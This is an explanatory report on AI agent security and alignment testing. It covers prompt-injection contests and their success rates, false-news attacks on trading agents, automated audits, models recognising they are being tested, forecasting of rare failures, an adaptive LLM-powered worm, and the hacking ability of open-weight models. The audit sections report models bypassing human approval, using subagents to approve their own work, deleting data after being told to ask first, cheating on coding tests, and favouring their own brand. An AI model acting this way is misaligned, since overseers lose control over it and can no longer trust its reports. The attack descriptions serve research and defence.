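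Customers can also change a model's resistance to planted instructions by turning off its reasoning to save money. Turning it off raised the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 5 from 2.25% to 6.04% in computer use but made almost no difference in coding. On Opus 4.8, it raised the rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding and lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. These results follow no obvious rule, so a company would have to test the agent with the settings it plans to use.

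### Contests between human attackers

A model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones. Gray Swan therefore runs public contests in which people compete to break agents, and it uses some of the successful attacks to build benchmarks.

*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a month-long contest that appears to be the source of Gray Swan's first such benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART). The organizers set up 50 agents for jobs such as sales, shopping and handling email, using models from 10 developers. The agents had more than 100 rules between them, such as not revealing company data. Contestants made over 2 million attempts to get the agents to break these rules and succeeded against every agent.

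This result can't show whether larger models resist better. Two million attempts on 50 agents average 40,000 per agent. If only one attempt in 10,000 worked, and the attempts were independent, an agent would still have a 98% chance of failing at least once, so very resistant and very weak models would both count as broken.

The ART benchmark separates models better because it limits the number of attempts. Haiku 4.5 had some of the best scores among the 25 model variants that Gray Swan compared in 2025, despite being Anthropic's smallest current model. By mid-2026, recent Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks in ART, so Anthropic stopped using it as its main comparison with other developers' models.

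Gray Swan built the replacement with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It covers 28 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause damage that is hard to undo, such as deleting data or making a payment. The organizers held another contest and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. With so many such attacks available, an attacker can plant a text without knowing which model will read it, so using a variety of models gives less protection than one might hope.

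On this benchmark, Sonnet 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were not targets in the contest that produced the attacks, but it doesn't say whether Opus 4.8 was. Models that were targets, such as Sonnet 4.6, are at a disadvantage because contestants designed attacks to work on them.

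Anthropic and Gray Swan also held a one-week contest with cash prizes and 11 new scenarios. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. Each could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, so nobody could inflate a model's failure rate by repeating a trick that worked.

| Model | Successful attacks | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 526 |
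| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 526 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | 15 |
| Weakest model in the contest | 14.29% | 7 |

Attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's small tier, succeeded 35 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. But GPT-5.5 also did much worse than Sonnet 5, so the developer seems to matter at least as much as the tier. Anthropic's models ran without the extra protections in its products, while the others ran as their developers sell them, so the test conditions don't explain Anthropic's lead. However, Anthropic helped organize the contest and published the results, and 11 scenarios is a small sample.

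The contest also predated the release of GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5, two of the cheapest models on sale in late 2026, so it doesn't show how well they would resist the same attackers.

### What it costs to break an agent

An attack's success rate doesn't measure how much computation the attacker used. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure* that tests with a fixed number of attempts treat all attacks as if they needed the same amount, even though the amounts can differ by orders of magnitude. They propose measuring the attacker's total computation. They studied jailbreaks, but the same problem affects tests of planted instructions.

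A less established test measures the cost of breaking an agent in dollars. *ACE*, posted under the username zachdotai (2026), announced a benchmark in which an automated attacker tries to break an agent and the testers add up the price of the tokens the attacker uses. They tested six budget models in the same setup. Breaking the agent cost an average of $10.21 on Haiku 4.5, $1.15 on GPT-5.4 Nano, and less than $1 on each of Gemini Flash-Lite, DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Small 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

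These figures are weak evidence. Fabraix, which made the benchmark, calls it early work and expects its method to change. The company also builds security products for AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe agents are easy to break. Still, the ninefold gap between the two most resistant models fits the other evidence that cheap models vary a lot.

Even $10.21 is a small expense if the attacker can reuse the attack. If it worked on 10,000 similar agents, it would cost about a tenth of a cent per agent to develop. The $10.21 price might discourage someone who wants a $5 discount from one shop's support agent, but not someone planting text on a page that thousands of agents read.

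The dollar cost of an attack also falls when tokens get cheaper. If the attacker's costs fell 13-fold in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, breaking Haiku 4.5 would cost 79 cents, even though Haiku hadn't changed. Measuring the computation an attack uses would avoid this problem, but it is less useful for judging whether the attack would be profitable.

### One false report and many trading agents

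Planted text can also mislead an agent without containing any instructions. Wang and Saxena (2026) studied this in *Fake News, Real Crashes* with a simple trading agent that reads market data and news about a stock, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Most of their tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old, inexpensive OpenAI model. They argue that small investors would choose such a model because they need quick decisions on many stocks at little cost.

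The researchers added one invented item to the agent's news and recorded whether its decision, including the number of shares, changed. They repeated this with different texts on 15 US stocks. False information changed 62% of the decisions, and planted instructions changed 14%. The figure for planted instructions is 16% without those about misusing tools, which this agent didn't have. In 150 runs with nothing added, the decision never changed, so random variation doesn't explain the results.

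The difference makes sense because the agent's job is to act on news, and an instruction to forget its trading rules conflicts with that job. A classifier that looks for hidden commands would also miss a false report, which can be worded exactly like a true one. Two false reports of about 30 words each changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks, every time.

Wang and Saxena then tried five of the strongest attacks on more expensive models, using five stocks.

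| Model | Decisions changed by false reports of company events | Decisions changed by all five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 45% |

The larger models resisted better, but these attacks still changed nearly half of their decisions. GPT-4o was good at noticing when invented market signals contradicted the real data it had. Neither model could check whether an event at a company had really happened, because neither had another source to consult.

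In these tests, a marker identified the added text as adversarial. Wang and Saxena also ran a version with the false item mixed into ordinary headlines, as it would be in practice. The false item changed 72% of decisions on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 70% on GPT-4.1-mini, 60% on GPT-4o-mini and 46% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had ignored the marked version every time, so a buyer who saw only that test would have thought it was immune.

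All of these models were out of date by late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But even a very capable agent will have trouble with a good forgery if it can't check the report against another source.

The larger risk described in the study is that thousands of agents could read the same false report and trade in the same direction within seconds. The experiments didn't test this, because each involved one trading system at a time. But the same texts worked on models from three companies, which makes the risk more plausible.

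Other results suggest that the agents wouldn't all react the same way. A set of fake market signals changed 91% of the agent's decisions to hold but only 12% of its decisions to buy. The attacks' average success rate was 70% in the agent's most aggressive mode and 28% when it was told to trade conservatively. Real agents have different instructions and own different stocks, so a false report would probably affect many of them and leave many others unaffected.

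Even if only some agents obeyed, their orders could add up to a lot of money. In a simulation with $20,000 available to trade, each successful attack that pushed the agent to buy led it to commit about $16,000. If 1,000 such agents read a report and half of them acted on it, they would place $8 million in orders. That might have little effect on the share price of a company the size of Apple but could move the price of a thinly traded stock. The simulation used historical prices that didn't respond to the agent's orders, so it can't show how large orders must be to move a price. An attacker would also need their own money and brokerage account to profit from the price change.

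Adding more agents helped only in some arrangements. In one, three analyst agents assessed the stock separately, another agent combined their views, and a trading agent made the decision. This cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 9%. When the three analysts debated one another instead, the rate was 74%, because the false story spread between them and came to look like a consensus. The first arrangement needs five model calls instead of one, which is affordable with small models but slows the agent down. The researchers didn't test a report designed to get past this arrangement.

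They also suggest limiting how much an agent can trade on a single unconfirmed report. They haven't measured how well this works, but the limit would reduce losses even when the agent believes the report.

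## Tests for unrequested harm, and what small tests say about mass use

An agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for, for example by reporting that it finished a job it gave up on. A fixed list of prompts is a poor test for this because testers can't think of everything an agent might do wrong, so developers now use another model to look for harmful behavior.

### How an automated audit works

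In an automated audit, an auditor model is given a short description of a situation. It writes the tested model's standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up the tools and their results. The tested model acts as if the situation were real. If nothing interesting happens, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A grader model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deceiving the user or taking drastic steps nobody asked for.

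Anthropic audited Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, using Sonnet 4.5 as both auditor and grader. Sonnet 4.5 scored 830 transcripts on 18 measures. The averages include transcripts on unrelated topics, so they are useful mainly for comparing models.

In June 2026, Anthropic ran a larger audit of Sonnet 5, using about 1,450 situations twice each. In some sessions, the agent worked on a real, isolated computer instead of receiving made-up results. Others continued real sessions from within Anthropic where a model had acted recklessly.

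The overall score in both audits combines harm the model does on its own initiative with help it gives to users who mean harm. According to a review in the Sonnet 5 system card, most of the bad behavior appeared only when the auditor pushed for it. A poor score is therefore a sign of weakness under pressure, not a measure of how often the model causes accidents.

### Are smaller models worse behaved?

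Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better than the larger Sonnet 4.5 on overall misbehavior and much better than Haiku 3.5. Anthropic was not confident that the small lead over Sonnet was real. It also gave Haiku 4.5 a lighter assessment, without a study of its internal workings, because the model did not advance the frontier.

One of the smaller tests found that Haiku 4.5 had a slight bias toward Claude models. Haiku recommended Model B when it was given a table of performance figures for three unnamed models. When Model A was labeled as a Claude model, Haiku recommended Model A and gave a different reason. It often admitted that it might be biased, and it didn't favor Claude when the performance gap was large. This bias would matter little in one conversation, but it could shift a lot of spending if thousands of companies used the same agent to choose suppliers.

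Sonnet 5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 but worse than the larger Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It rarely did anything alarming on its own initiative, but it tended to avoid human approval. It sometimes created subagents to approve its own work, or deleted information after being told to ask first. During training, it overwrote a colleague's bug fix without asking, reasoning that the changes weren't "real".

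Anthropic rated the risk from Sonnet 5's misbehavior as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The risk can be higher even if the model behaves better, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

Smaller models did not consistently behave worse in the two audits. Haiku 4.5 came out about two weeks after Sonnet 4.5 and did about as well, possibly because Anthropic trained them in similar ways. Sonnet 5 was newer than Opus 4.8 but did worse, possibly in part because it is smaller. Anthropic also flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as "unhealthy", which may have affected its behavior. Mythos 5, a top model, was only roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. The audits of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used different situations and graders, so their scores can't be compared directly.

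Tests of cheating on coding tasks also had mixed results. In one, Anthropic used hard problems on which earlier models had often cheated by writing code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. In another, the task was impossible, and the agent could either say so or cheat. The table shows how often each model cheated.

| Model | Hard problems | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, told not to cheat |
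|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 33% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |

Haiku 4.5 cheated more than Sonnet 4.5 on the hard problems but less on the impossible ones. Opus 4.1, the most expensive of the four models, cheated most on the impossible problems. Every model cheated less when told not to, but Haiku 4.5 still cheated on almost a quarter of the impossible problems. A company using Haiku 4.5 to write code would need to check the code even after telling the model not to cheat.

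There is less public evidence on the newest small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Its Fastest Model, At 75% Lower Cost* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that it did better than Haiku 4.5 on almost all alignment checks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* reports that it did better on all of them. Neither article gives scores or compares Haiku 5.5 with larger models on these checks.

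### When a model recognizes a test

An audit is less informative if the model can tell it is being audited. In a fraud scenario, Sonnet 5 wrote in its reasoning that "this is a simulated environment for an AI agent evaluation". A model that notices this might behave better than it would with a real user. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it could also behave worse, because it may conclude that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

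After Anthropic filtered out unrealistic situations, Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of this evaluation awareness in 9% of its transcripts, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. In an earlier version of the test without the filter, Haiku 4.5's rate was more than seven times that of Opus 4.1.

The problem was worse in three older scenarios, which give a model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly in all three, but Anthropic didn't count the result as evidence of safety because the model so often said it was probably being tested.

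Even 9% of transcripts can matter if they are the ones most likely to go wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 17 of 830 transcripts, or 2%, and in none of the 75 where it mentions a test. If it would have misbehaved in half of those 75 had it treated them as real, its true rate of misbehavior would be about 6.5%.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Haiku's awareness was hiding urgent problems. It pointed to its study of Sonnet 4.5's internal workings, Sonnet 4.5's good behavior since release, and Haiku's limited abilities. The first two reasons are about a different model, so they apply to Haiku only to the extent that the two models are alike.

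In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi gave a better argument for Sonnet itself, which is that it had also improved on some tests that put it in situations it could easily meet in ordinary use, with nothing to show it was being tested. He still thought the model's awareness of being tested had affected many of the results.

Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested in about 6% of its audit transcripts, significantly more often than earlier models in the same audit. This figure can't be compared with Haiku's 9% because the audits differed. Anthropic also measured unstated awareness of being tested by looking for associated patterns in the model's internal activity, and by asking the model afterwards how likely each transcript was to be a test. Both methods separated fully invented scenarios from real sessions. But the internal patterns could not separate real sessions from audits built out of real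 sessions, which suggests that realistic material makes audits harder for the model to tell from real use.

These measurements show whether Sonnet 5 could recognize a test, but not how much that recognition changed its behavior. Anthropic calls the level of awareness "concerningly high" but says its effects on behavior have been modest so far.

Later research partly supports the first claim. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites several studies that found effects. In one, Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing thoughts about being tested. Another found that increasing or reducing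 a model's awareness of being tested changed its behavior, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model.

These findings are compatible if effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. So even if test awareness has a small average effect, it could still have affected a particular model's audit. At least one outside evaluator has refused to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument*.

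Ignoring only the transcripts that mention a test wouldn't solve the problem either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and ordinary prompts in all six models studied. Given one of each, a simple detector using a model's internal activity would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time.

Haiku 4.5 mentioned being tested somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, although earlier research suggests that larger models are better at recognizing tests, which should make cheap models easier to test. Smaller models may be worse at recognizing tests but no less likely to say so when they recognize one.

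### What a test with no failures proves

Even a model that treats every test as real can have failures too rare for the test to find. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

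Anthropic's coding test of Sonnet 5 ran 122 prompts ten times each, for a total of 1,220 runs. A test of that size with no failures would put the failure rate below 3/1,220, or about 0.25%. Even with that result, a service with ten million sessions a day could have anywhere from zero to about 25,000 failures a day.

The true limit is weaker because repeated runs of one prompt tend to give the same result. The table uses the earlier formula for effective sample size.

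| Correlation between runs of the same prompt | Effective number of runs | Highest likely failure rate | Possible failures per day in ten million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,220 | 0.25% | 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 222 | 1.4% | 135,000 |
| 1 | 122 | 2.5% | 246,000 |

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask. Auditors deliberately choose extreme situations, so ordinary sessions probably fail less often than audited ones. But auditors also miss situations they didn't think of, and their results put no upper bound on the failure rate in those situations.

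A developer would need about 30 million test runs without a failure to show that a service with ten million sessions a day would probably have no more than one failure a day. A cheap model makes this more practical. Running the earlier three-page reading task 30 million times would cost about $69,000 on Haiku 5.5 and $5.5 million on Claude Fable 5.2.

Finding 30 million different, realistic tasks would be much harder. Grading them would also be a problem, because a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would produce 30,000 false alarms, which people would have to check to find a handful of real failures.

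### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A prompt that seems safe on the first try may still produce a harmful response once in 10,000 tries. They call the chance of a harmful response the prompt's elicitation probability, p.

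Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high values of p. The method estimates how high the worst value will be when users send many more prompts than the test contained. It has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in the test. The tester can sample many responses to each prompt, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful response directly from the model.
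2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. The slope, a, is negative because high scores are rare.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for unusually large values, such as the highest flood in a century. The line implies that −ln p for the worst of n prompts shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

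Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times as large. The remaining rows of the table follow the same pattern.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
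| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 10 million | 2.19 | 11% |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably have found no failures in this case. But the forecast is that, among ten million users, someone is likely to send a prompt that produces a failure about once in nine tries.

The developer can also estimate the chance of at least one failure across all the prompts as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula for rare failures, except that each prompt has its own failure rate.

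Most of the experiments involved misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both were to give a specific harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest likelihood among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

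The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. Some missed by much more, which raised the average error over all settings to a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so the average absolute error was under two percentage points. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on average prompts. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

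A second experiment tested something closer to unrequested harm. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used small tests to forecast the highest chance that any set of instructions would lead the model to choose the bad option, and the forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the bad option the likelier choice, which is when the method is most needed. A model may also act differently as an agent with real tools than it does on a quiz.

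The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, that the ten riskiest prompts show how risk is distributed at the extreme, and that the pattern continues beyond the range tested. The first assumption can fail when criminals change their prompts until something works, and may also fail when lower prices lead honest users to try agents on new kinds of work. The third is doubtful for mass use, because going from 1,000 test prompts to ten million sessions a day means extrapolating by a factor of 10,000, while the largest extrapolation in these worst-case experiments was a factor of 900.

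### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make its test prompts more realistic by taking them from past conversations with users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI tried this on ChatGPT. They took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, they measured the same misbehavior in real use to see how well the test had predicted it. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

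When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, the replay was right 92% of the time, and OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time.

The replay was less impressive at predicting the size of the change. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Most rates hadn't changed much, so this was a hard baseline to beat. The replay did beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

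The worst forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. At ten million conversations a day, a developer would expect 170 daily cases and get 3,520. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly.

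Replays also reduce evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. In tests designed to catch bad behavior, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things. An unreleased agent can't safely rerun old jobs on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool results. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. When a model was shown a real session and an imitated one and asked to pick the real one, it was wrong 49.5%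 of the time, about the same as guessing. Replaying sessions with the same model that first ran them, GPT-5.4, gave rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones, but forecasting the behavior of a new model is harder.

There is less evidence about cheap agents. The ChatGPT study covered only OpenAI's reasoning models and left out the API, which companies use to build their own agents. The employees in the coding study may also be more careful than the average user. Developers of open-weight models can't replay most of their models' use, because they have no record of it.

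Public data can partly fill that gap for chat. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. No one has yet shown that a public collection would work as well for agents.

Replays can also miss very rare failures. If something goes wrong once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem risky and then correcting for the uneven sample. But this wouldn't catch a failure that depends on an ability or tool that wasn't available in the old conversations.

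## Experiments with inexpensive and open-weight models as attack tools

Outside researchers have also built attack tools from cheap models and measured how far they get on test systems. These experiments are closer to a real attack than refusal tests are, because the agent has to find and exploit a weakness. They also cover open-weight models, whose developers can't study most of their use.

### A worm that runs on stolen computers

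A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. Older worms came with a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks used. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine it reaches.

The model is open-weight and small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs a copy of the model. On a weaker machine, it installs only the surrounding program, which sends prompts to an infected machine that has a GPU. The model runs on the victims' computers, so no AI company sees the requests or can block them.

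The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They had given every machine weaknesses common on real company networks. Each run lasted seven days without human help.

| Result | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | |
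| Machines where the worm gained elevated access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines where it installed a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper gives the middle share as 73.8% of the network, but that figure appears to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses rather than by the 33 machines.

The worm also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. This could be a serious problem for organizations that install updates slowly. WannaCry, a worm that hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, exploited a flaw that had been patched months earlier.

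Earlier studies had found models of this size too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues think small models can make good enough decisions but have too little knowledge of hacking. Their program gives the model relevant guidance at each stage, records the model's findings, and combines answers from several differently worded prompts. They withheld many details to avoid helping criminals, so other researchers can't yet check how much of the success came from the program. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

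The experiment leaves out two of the main obstacles a real worm would face: detection, and machines without an obvious weakness. The researchers deliberately gave their worm no way to hide, so the results don't show whether it could escape notice on a monitored network.

That second difference could determine whether a worm spreads at all. An outbreak grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. Suppose a copy can reach ten other machines and takes over 62% of those with a weakness. If all ten have a weakness, as in the experiment, it makes about six new copies. If only one in ten does, it makes about 0.6, and the outbreak dies out. Under these assumptions, the outbreak grows only if more than about 16% of machines have a weakness.

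Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional infection at zero. By the earlier profit formula, almost any success rate would then be worthwhile, but the attacker still has to build the worm and find a way to make money from the infected machines. The worm also has to find GPUs, which many small offices don't have.

### An attack for 63 cents

In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of a different kind of attack. They built an agent that checks whether an AI service leaks information. For example, it tries to find out whether a particular photo was in a model's training data, or to train a copy of the model from the service's answers.

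The researchers set up 20 image-recognition services and ran the AttackPilot agent five times against each. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, AttackPilot completed every applicable attack in every run, at an average cost of 62.7 cents in tokens. An existing agent designed for machine-learning research completed only 26.3% in the same environment. AttackPilot was nearly as good as a human expert using a standard tool, with an average accuracy 1.0% lower at identifying training data.

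However, Wu and colleagues gave the agent ready-made attack scripts, suitable datasets and written guidance on the difficult choices. The 62.7 cents also excludes the cost of the computing needed to run those scripts. The result therefore shows that an agent can cheaply carry out a known procedure, but not what inventing one would cost. The researchers intended the tool for audits, and it doesn't break into networks.

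GPT-4o was not especially cheap. If the cost of equally good work fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the same run would cost 6 to 13 cents a year later.

### How far open-weight models trail

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released during most of 2025.

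AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. The costs below cover only the tasks that both models in a given row solved on all five attempts.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap in release dates | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
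| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The open models did less well on longer attacks. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-priced model that was seven months older.

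A run of 100 million tokens on this network cost about $85 on Opus, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek. An attacker could run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one run on Opus. The extra runs would help if DeepSeek sometimes got further by luck, but not if it always got stuck at the same step. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but tested the open models on other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

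AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The experiment Puri cited suggests that persuasion, for example, may depend less on a model's size. A criminal who mainly needs convincing text may already have a good enough model, while one who needs to break into a company's network may have to wait for a better one.

Tests of newer open models show that their gap with closed models can change quickly and depends heavily on the test. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity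 Gains* (2026) reports that Kimi did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 of them on average.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August and seems to have been much better at this. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts when Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and restricted to selected users, did so in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

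Anthropic's tests need outside confirmation because it competes with Z.ai. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* provides some, reporting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading US systems.

As in AISI's tests, the gap looks larger for long attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios weren't identical.

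Anthropic also tried the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on two already public flaws. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, using $20.40 of tokens at Z.ai's prices and 20 minutes of human attention. At a hypothetical $90 an hour, those 20 minutes would cost $30, more than the tokens.

Some open-weight models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic’s Claude Mythos*. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 372 gigabytes, so it needs a server with several large GPUs. A worm couldn't copy it onto an ordinary office computer. A criminal can rent a server or pay a hosting company for access, but either leaves a record with the provider.

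### Why a developer can't recall a downloaded model

GLM-5.2 also had very weak safeguards. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Some of Opus's refusals may have been wrong, since some of these tasks have legitimate uses, but a model that refuses none of them gives no protection against a user who means harm.

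GLM-5.3 also refused none of the tasks in Irregular's attack scenarios. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their usual safeguards.

Better training would help only up to a point, because developers can keep screening requests and fixing jailbreaks only on models they host. For example, FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many requests, but those companies can still block them.

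A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot screen or record its use. Users can retrain it to stop refusing requests, which AISI says is often easy. The developer can remove the model from its website, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them.

Hosting companies can add classifiers, and Z.ai can protect its own paid service. These measures make misuse less convenient, but they don't stop anyone who has a suitable server.

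A developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners earlier access. Two weeks may be enough to patch a few important programs, but many organizations take longer to install a patch.

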